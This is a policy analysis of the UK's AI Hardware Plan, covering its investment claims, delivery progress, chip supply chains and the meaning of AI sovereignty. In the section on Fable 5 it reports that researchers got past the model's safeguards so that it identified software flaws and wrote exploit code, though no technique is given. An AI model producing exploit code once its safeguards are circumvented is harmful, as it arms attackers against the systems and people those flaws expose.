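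| Stargate UK, by OpenAI and Nscale | Up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later | Paused in April 2026 |
| Loughton data centre, by Nscale and Microsoft | More than 23,000 GPUs, opening in 2026 | Microsoft withdrew in October 2026; no grid power until the 2030s |

In the hardware plan, the UK government described the £28bn for AI Growth Zones as "confirmed" but did not say which projects the figure included. When the Guardian asked about AI investments like these, the government replied that the numbers came from the companies and that it had no way to audit them, according to Briefly's *Missing money, shipped chips and a 350,000% profit*, which quotes the newspaper's investigation.

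At least one of the headline investment figures for the zones was a government estimate, not a pledge. In September 2025 the government said the North East zone was set to attract up to £20bn. A freedom of information request by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption later showed that this was DSIT's estimate of how much more investment it would take to use all the site's electricity. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) adds that ten large data centres in the region already had planning permission six months before the government created the zone, and that no more were planned. EuropeanPowell advised on the group's report, so the paper is not an independent account of it.

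According to Prolific North's *£8.2bn Scottish datacentre development running out of steam?* (2026), the Guardian reported in July that the project's developers had misrepresented their plans to bring a nuclear reactor's worth of power to a rural site. If the government counted this project in the £28bn, it makes up more than a quarter of the total. Sites at Culham in Oxfordshire and in North Wales had not found private investors when Verdict reported on the zones in the spring.

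Even a completed project may be worth less to Britain than its price suggests. Nscale and the American cloud company CoreWeave have both indicated that they will spend much of their investment on Nvidia chips. That money goes mostly to an American supplier, and although the equipment would be in Britain, the companies will rent some of the chips to American technology firms.

*Introducing Stargate UK* said only that OpenAI would "explore" taking up to 8,000 GPUs, which left it free to take none. OpenAI may also have had reasons for pausing the project besides regulation and energy costs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) noted that the company was cutting back its spending plans before a stock market listing. The government's help with energy bills in growth zones does not start until 2027, a year after the first GPUs were due.

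Loughton was a firmer plan and a much bigger loss, since it would have had more than four times as many GPUs as Isambard-AI. Nscale told the BBC that it still intended to build there (Ingham, 2026, *Microsoft pulls out of Nscale's £2bn Loughton AI data centre*), but it will have to find a power supply and another main customer. The company lost $1bn in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $140.6m, so it can't easily build an expensive data centre and wait for someone to rent it.

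Ofgem has also proposed a fee to deter speculative projects from joining the grid queue. Connection offers for large electricity users rose from 41GW to 125GW in seven months, more than twice Britain's peak demand. Under the proposal, a large data centre would pay between £237,500 and £712,500 per megawatt when it accepted an offer, and get the money back once it was connected. For a 90MW site like Loughton, that would be £21m to £64m. A developer with real customers could probably borrow this, but a speculator would risk losing it. The fee would also give ministers a better way to count investment, because a company that has paid it stands to lose the money if it pulls out.

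None of this has changed the government's policy. In November the growth minister said data centres would go ahead as "essential infrastructure" (Chen, 2026, *UK has no plans to slow down AI data center construction*). Some private projects are also getting built. Nebius, for example, is fitting out sites in existing data centres, which already have power or will get it soon.

### Did the government deliver £300m in six months?

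On 8 December 2026, six months after the hardware plan came out, the Cabinet Office said that "more than £300 million of investment has been delivered". It did not show how it had reached that total, as EconoTimes' *Britain Says AI Hardware Support Topped £300 Million Since June* (2026) pointed out. The announcement covered eight main items:

| Item | Amount | Type | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from Fractile, OLIX and Lumai | £146.8m | Contracts signed | Late; hardware due in early 2028 |
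| Stakes in Fractile, OLIX, Callosum and Tendrils, another hardware company | No total published | Equity invested | Done |
| Research on energy-efficient computing | £35m | Research calls opened | Projects still to be carried out |
| Semiconductor skills | £48m | Commitment, partly spent | 700 bursaries awarded; schools programme starts in January 2027 |
| Scaling Inference Lab | £25m | Commitment | Lab already running; £5m of this is new |
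| Hardware security | £18m | Commitment | Secure Hardware Lab announced |
| AIRR Foundry | £9.8m | Commitment | Announced that day |
| Cloud credits from Amazon Web Services | Up to £25m | Private support | Announced that week |

The seven published amounts add up to £307.6m, which may be how the government got its figure. If so, it counted credits from an American company, a supercomputer it had announced the same day, and a skills budget that runs until 2028. It might instead have left some of these out and included its equity investments, but the size of those is mostly secret.

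Most of what the government promised has not been delivered. The chip contracts are the closest to delivery, because the government has now promised to buy something from named companies. They account for just under half of £300m and 13% of the whole hardware plan. But the companies have not delivered any chips for the supercomputer, and the government has not said whether it has paid them.

Some of the progress also came before the six months began. Callosum already had its investment when the plan came out, and the 700 bursaries probably include 300 from the academic year that started in autumn 2025. The stakes in companies are real investments, but the Sovereign AI Fund paid for them, and its money is not part of the £1.1bn.

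The clearest missed deadline is for the chip contracts, which were due in the summer. The larger parts of the plan have barely started: the supercomputer's site and GPUs (£350m), the second purchase of specialised chips (£250m) and the Playground Global fund (up to £150m). In its call for potential hosts, DSIT reserved the right to stop the process at any time.

Together these three parts make up two-thirds of the £1.1bn. Most of this money is not late, because the supercomputer's second phase isn't due until 2029–30. Six months is also a short time to spend public money well, especially when a new prime minister has just abolished the department in charge. The government could have said that it had signed £146.8m of contracts and opened £35m of research calls, which would have been a respectable claim.

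### Which promises does the government keep?

Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith all went to universities that already ran large computers, and all three use chips from established companies. Zenith was especially quick. Ministers were still promising its £36m in February 2026, and by June they were listing it among Britain's national facilities. An experienced host can reuse its buildings, power supply and staff, which removes several common causes of delay.

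But a good host does not guarantee that a machine gets built. Edinburgh's university had decades of experience, a new wing and a 30MW grid connection, and ministers still cancelled its machine. The same ministers finished Isambard-AI, which was under construction when they took office, most likely because cancelling it would have wasted money already spent on hardware, while cancelling Edinburgh's machine saved £800m not yet committed to a supplier. Isambard-AI was also much cheaper, and with so few projects the pattern could be partly luck.

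Edinburgh's power supply later helped to rescue the project. The National Audit Office found that the new machine could start up in 2027 only because the university had already paid for the grid connection. For the same reason, the AI supercomputer needs a site that already has power.

Programmes that outlast one government or one spending review are more vulnerable. AIRR's expansion lost £500m in 2024 and regained twice as much in 2025, which made it hard for universities and suppliers to plan. The AI supercomputer faces the same risk. Britain must hold a general election by August 2029, before the full service is due. UKRI's current budget ends in March 2030, and the Treasury has not yet set budgets for the period after that, when most of the machine's running costs will fall. DSIT has said only that it "may" provide extra money for those costs.

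By December 2026 the government had signed contracts for £146.8m of the £750m supercomputer, leaving about £603m that a future chancellor could cut fairly easily. Signing the remaining contracts early would protect the project, but it could also leave researchers with old chips. To reduce that risk, the government could agree the budget and the supplier before the election but keep the right to choose the newest suitable chips closer to delivery. The Treasury could also give AIRR a ten-year budget like the quantum centre's, so that there is enough money to run the machine when it opens.

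## How much independence can the plan give Britain?

The AI Hardware Plan could make Britain a more useful supplier of chips, but it can't free the country from foreign control of its AI. A British-designed chip still needs American design software and a factory abroad, and the strongest AI models are American. Four days after the plan came out, a US government order cut Britain off from two of those models, and British chips would have made almost no difference.

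### What "sovereign" can mean

People use "sovereign" to mean at least four things. It can mean that a computer is on British soil, that a British organisation owns it, or that foreign legal orders cannot reach it. It can also mean that Britain has leverage because it supplies something other countries need, so they would hesitate to cut Britain off. Governments pick whichever meaning suits them, and *Securing the future of trusted semiconductor supply chains*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls the term "ill-defined".

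A machine can be sovereign in one sense and not in another. Researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities ask three separate questions about a country's compute, according to an abstract in *人工智能计算主权*: how much is on its territory, who owns the data centres, and who supplies the chips. Nebius's new data centres will be in Britain, but the company is Dutch and its chips are American. Isambard-AI is in Britain and belongs to a British university, but it also uses American chips.

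The British government mainly claims that the plan will give Britain leverage. Kendall told London Tech Week that Britain should be "an indispensable partner", and the government wrote in the plan that it wanted "strategic leverage" in the areas that mattered most. According to Hazell, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defined sovereignty as having enough leverage for Britain to make its own choices. Hazell also heard Oliver Ilott, a senior DSIT official, say he wanted Britain to be the easiest country in which to deploy foreign models.

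Ministers have also used stronger language. In the same speech, Kendall said Britain must gain "greater sovereign control" over AI, and in her foreword to the plan she rejected continued dependence on technologies that others develop and control. These statements sound like a promise of independence, which the plan does not offer. Leverage is also harder to check than location or ownership, because it depends on how other governments would behave in a dispute.

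### Who could cut off a British chip?

Designing a chip in Britain brings one step of a long process under British control:

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments with most power over supply | What the plan does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany) | United States | Promises better access for small companies |
| Chip design | Arm, Fractile, OLIX and Lumai, with many foreign rivals | Britain, for British designs | Grants, purchases and investment |
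| Manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | Taiwan, United States | Promises a network of trusted manufacturers |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | South Korea, United States | No specific measure |
| Servers | Dell and HPE (US), Taiwanese manufacturers | United States, Taiwan | Buys some from Lumai |
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (US) | United States | Hopes to get British hardware into public contracts |
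| AI models | American companies; Chinese ones for many open models | United States, China | No specific measure |

A modern chip can have billions of transistors, so engineers need specialised software to lay it out and check it. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the main suppliers to stop selling this software to China without a licence, then reversed the decision about five weeks later during trade talks. A British startup under a similar restriction would struggle to finish a design. Better access for small companies would cut their costs, but it would not change who controls the software.

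TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, and several governments could interrupt a British order there. Taiwan could refuse to export the chips, and China could blockade the island. The Netherlands could stop ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, from servicing TSMC's factories.

The United States could also block supplies, because it claims authority over some foreign-made chips if the factory uses American software or equipment, as TSMC does. It used this power in 2020 against the Chinese company Huawei, which designed its own phone chips and had TSMC make them in Taiwan. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders after the US changed its rules, and deliveries ended that September. The US has no such restriction on British companies and no obvious reason to impose one, but a British designer would have no more control over TSMC than Huawei had.

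Fractile also depends on memory suppliers. It stacks DRAM on its processors, and three companies in South Korea and the United States make most of the world's DRAM. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that memory for AI is already scarce.

Losing a chip supplier would take time to affect Britain, whereas a service that runs on somebody else's computers can stop the same day. Chips already in a British data centre would keep working whatever the US government decided, although they would eventually need spare parts and software updates. The new supercomputer could run for years on the chips it had.

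A foreign cloud company's British data centre offers limited protection. American law can require American companies to hand over data they hold abroad, and it is uncertain whether they could resist an order to stop serving a British customer. The companies say they could act independently of their government, but when PoliticsHome asked an interviewee whether they could, the interviewee replied, "It's not clear".

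### What happened to Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while only selected organisations could use Mythos 5, to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government's order arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21pm Eastern time (10:21pm in Britain).

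The US government did not publish its order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so the details come from Anthropic, lawyers and journalists. Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person access, anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). That included its own foreign employees in the United States. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, which threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

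Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Customers who used the new models through Amazon's or another company's cloud lost them too. The order applied to Anthropic wherever the customer or data centre was, so running the models in London would not have helped.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but more than 80 cyber security leaders also signed a letter asking the government to drop the restrictions.

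The order's legal basis was new. According to Mayer Brown, the Commerce Department had consistently treated remote use of software as something other than an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let the department regulate such use. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July a senior Commerce official told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. Allies had no way to anticipate the letter and prepare for it, as they can with a published rule.

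On 26 June the Commerce Department let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic restored it to a group of American organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, after an absence of about 19 days.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the US government earlier access to future models, dedicated staff and computing power for research, but announced no equivalent promises to Britain.

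### How badly did it affect Britain?

Starmer's government spent the weekend after the order asking the White House for an exemption. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Insiders expected Trump to lift the restriction for everyone instead, which is what happened.

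The Next Web also reported that hospitals, financial companies and government researchers had lost tools they had built into their work, but did not say how many. Alistair Carns, an MP who had just resigned as armed forces minister, wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model, according to CX Today's *Anthropic's Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*.

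The damage was probably small. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and they could go back to an older Claude model. The same order against a model that British hospitals and banks had used for a year would be far more serious. Other companies' models could also be restricted. The US government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

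### Would British chips have helped?

British chips could not have kept Fable 5 running, because Anthropic keeps the model's weights and no chip can run the model without them. Britain already had a large AI supercomputer in June, and the order did not stop it from working.

An open-weight model would have been more useful. Its developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run it. No government can remotely withdraw a copy already on a British computer. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments store such models, keep enough computing power to run them, and regularly practise switching to them. They estimate that this computing power would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars, well within the hardware plan's budget.

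Isambard-AI could probably provide this backup already. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which it recommends running on at least 64 linked accelerators. Isambard-AI has enough chips for 85 such groups. Using them all would stop research on the machine, but UKRI has reserved the right to pause projects for urgent national needs.

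The backup would be worse at some jobs. When the British and American governments' AI testing bodies had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, it succeeded once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, which the testers ran with some safeguards off, succeeded six or seven times. A council using AI to summarise documents might not notice the gap, but it would be clear to a security team that needs to find flaws before an attacker does.

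Kimi K3 is also Chinese, and the US has reportedly considered restricting access to Chinese open-weight models. If it asked allies to do the same, Britain's main supply and its backup would both depend on US decisions. A British model would avoid that, but the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* observed that none available in Britain could compete with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The hardware plan does not pay for one. Cosine's Lumen Sovereign may eventually offer a backup for coding, regardless of who makes the chips it runs on.

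British inference chips could still help a little. If they are as cheap to run as their designers claim, a backup service could handle more users for the same money. They would also give Britain another supplier if the US restricted chips instead of models. In January 2025, the Biden administration announced limits on AI chip exports to most countries. It gave Britain and 17 other close allies preferential access, and the Trump administration scrapped the rule before its main requirements took effect. But some of the powers the US has over Nvidia's chips would also apply to British chips made by TSMC.

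### How small is £1.1bn?

In October 2026, Fortune put Amazon's planned capital spending for the year at about $220bn, Alphabet's at up to $205bn, Microsoft's at about $170bn and Meta's at up to $145bn, a total of as much as $740bn. The hardware plan is worth about $1.5bn over several years. At that rate, the four companies would spend the same amount in about 18 hours. Some of their money goes on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but if half of it did, they would still spend the plan's value on AI in about 36 hours.

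Other governments quote much larger sums too, though they count different things:

| Programme | Headline sum | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Hardware Plan | £1.1bn | Public money, including a stake in a venture fund |
| Canada's compute strategy, 2024 | C$2bn (roughly £1.1bn) | Public money for supercomputers, data centres and access |
| France's AI pledges, February 2025 | €109bn | Mostly private investment, much of it foreign |
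| EU's InvestAI | €200bn | Public and private money the EU hopes to raise |
| United Arab Emirates, since early 2024 | $148bn | Reported AI investment at home and abroad |

Canada's programme is the fairest comparison because it also counts public money and is about the same size. But Canada's money is mainly for access to computing, while Britain is also trying to create chip suppliers. The EU wants four or five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 AI chips each. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a cluster of that size needs 130 to 180 megawatts, about six times as much as Britain's planned supercomputer.

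Spending more would not necessarily make Britain independent. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which about 70% of sovereign AI projects had a foreign partner, usually an American one. The United Arab Emirates has invested about 100 times the value of Britain's hardware plan but still had to accept American conditions on chips and limits on working with China. Europe's gigafactories will use imported chips. The British government was right not to try to own the whole supply chain, because even a budget several times larger would have left it dependent on many of the same companies.

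### Can a small country buy leverage?

ASML shows how a small country can matter. The Netherlands has about 18 million people, but nobody can make the most advanced chips without ASML's machines. Political scientists call this position a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can threaten to cut others off. Britain would need only one such product. Inference is a sensible place to look for it, because GPUs leave room for better designs there.

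Britain already has a little of this power through Arm. In 2022 Arm, already owned by SoftBank, decided not to sell its most powerful processor designs to China's Alibaba because it expected Britain and the US to refuse export licences, the Financial Times reported. British export law can therefore cover a foreign-owned company's technology, as long as enough of the work stays in Britain. This strengthens the case for the plan, which is more likely to keep engineers in the country than to prevent takeovers.

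The June order may also have created customers for suppliers outside the United States. Germany, France and the Netherlands had already moved some public services off Microsoft's systems, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026). The order gave them another reason to do so by treating allies as adversaries, as Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* argued. A European bank that wanted to rely less on American companies might choose British chips, even if they were designed with American software.

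A better inference chip is unlikely to become a chokepoint. A data centre that could not get Fractile's chips could buy from Nvidia, AMD or another startup and accept slower or more expensive answers, whereas a chipmaker that lost access to ASML's best machines would have no other supplier. The £400m for new chips may help British companies win sales, but it would not give Britain much power over anyone unless their products became almost irreplaceable.

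Even the Netherlands can't use ASML freely. The Dutch government has kept the company's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, largely under American pressure, and the machines contain important American parts. Britain would be in a similar position with chip companies that rely on American design software and customers.

It is also hard to see how Britain could have used chips as leverage in June. If Anthropic had already depended on Fractile's chips, ministers could have threatened to block their export. But a block would have hurt Anthropic, which opposed the order, and Fractile, which would have lost its largest customer, while affecting the Commerce Department only indirectly. Leverage could plausibly give American officials a reason to consult Britain before they act, though the Commerce Department did not even have other American agencies review this order.

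The AI Security Institute is a good test case because American companies already value its work. Chatham House wrote that it gives Britain international standing "that capital cannot buy". The institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but Britain got no exemption. In September Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 to test before release, although similar American organisations had access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before.

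Expertise alone has therefore not guaranteed Britain access. Chips might secure it better, since an AI company loses little by skipping a voluntary safety test but would lose speed or money by giving up a much better chip. But the first chips from the December contracts are not due until 2028, and foreign companies would take longer to become dependent on them.

British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* proposes that by the next general election Britain should have enough leverage to obtain a lasting guarantee of access to advanced AI. This goal is clearer than becoming "indispensable", which has no exact threshold, and voters could tell whether ministers had achieved it. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that a guarantee should include published criteria for restrictions, consultation before restrictions take effect, and exemptions for allies. They consider Britain's remaining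 exposure mainly diplomatic, but the hardware plan contains no agreement of this kind.

Britain could bargain alongside other countries that have the same problem. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) describes sharing sovereignty as one of four options, along with specialising, aligning with a superpower and hedging between suppliers. Sharing has risks too. Europe built the Galileo satellite system partly because the US could deny it GPS in a crisis. Britain helped pay for Galileo, then lost access to its secure government service after leaving the EU.

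Public compute could also be useful even if it doesn't win Britain leverage. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that a country needs only a small amount of computing under its own control, preferably pooled with others, to make its dependence reversible. The new supercomputer could do that for Britain even if every British chip in it performed poorly, because its GPUs could run open-weight models. The government would have to store those models in advance and practise switching essential services to them, but the hardware plan includes neither step.
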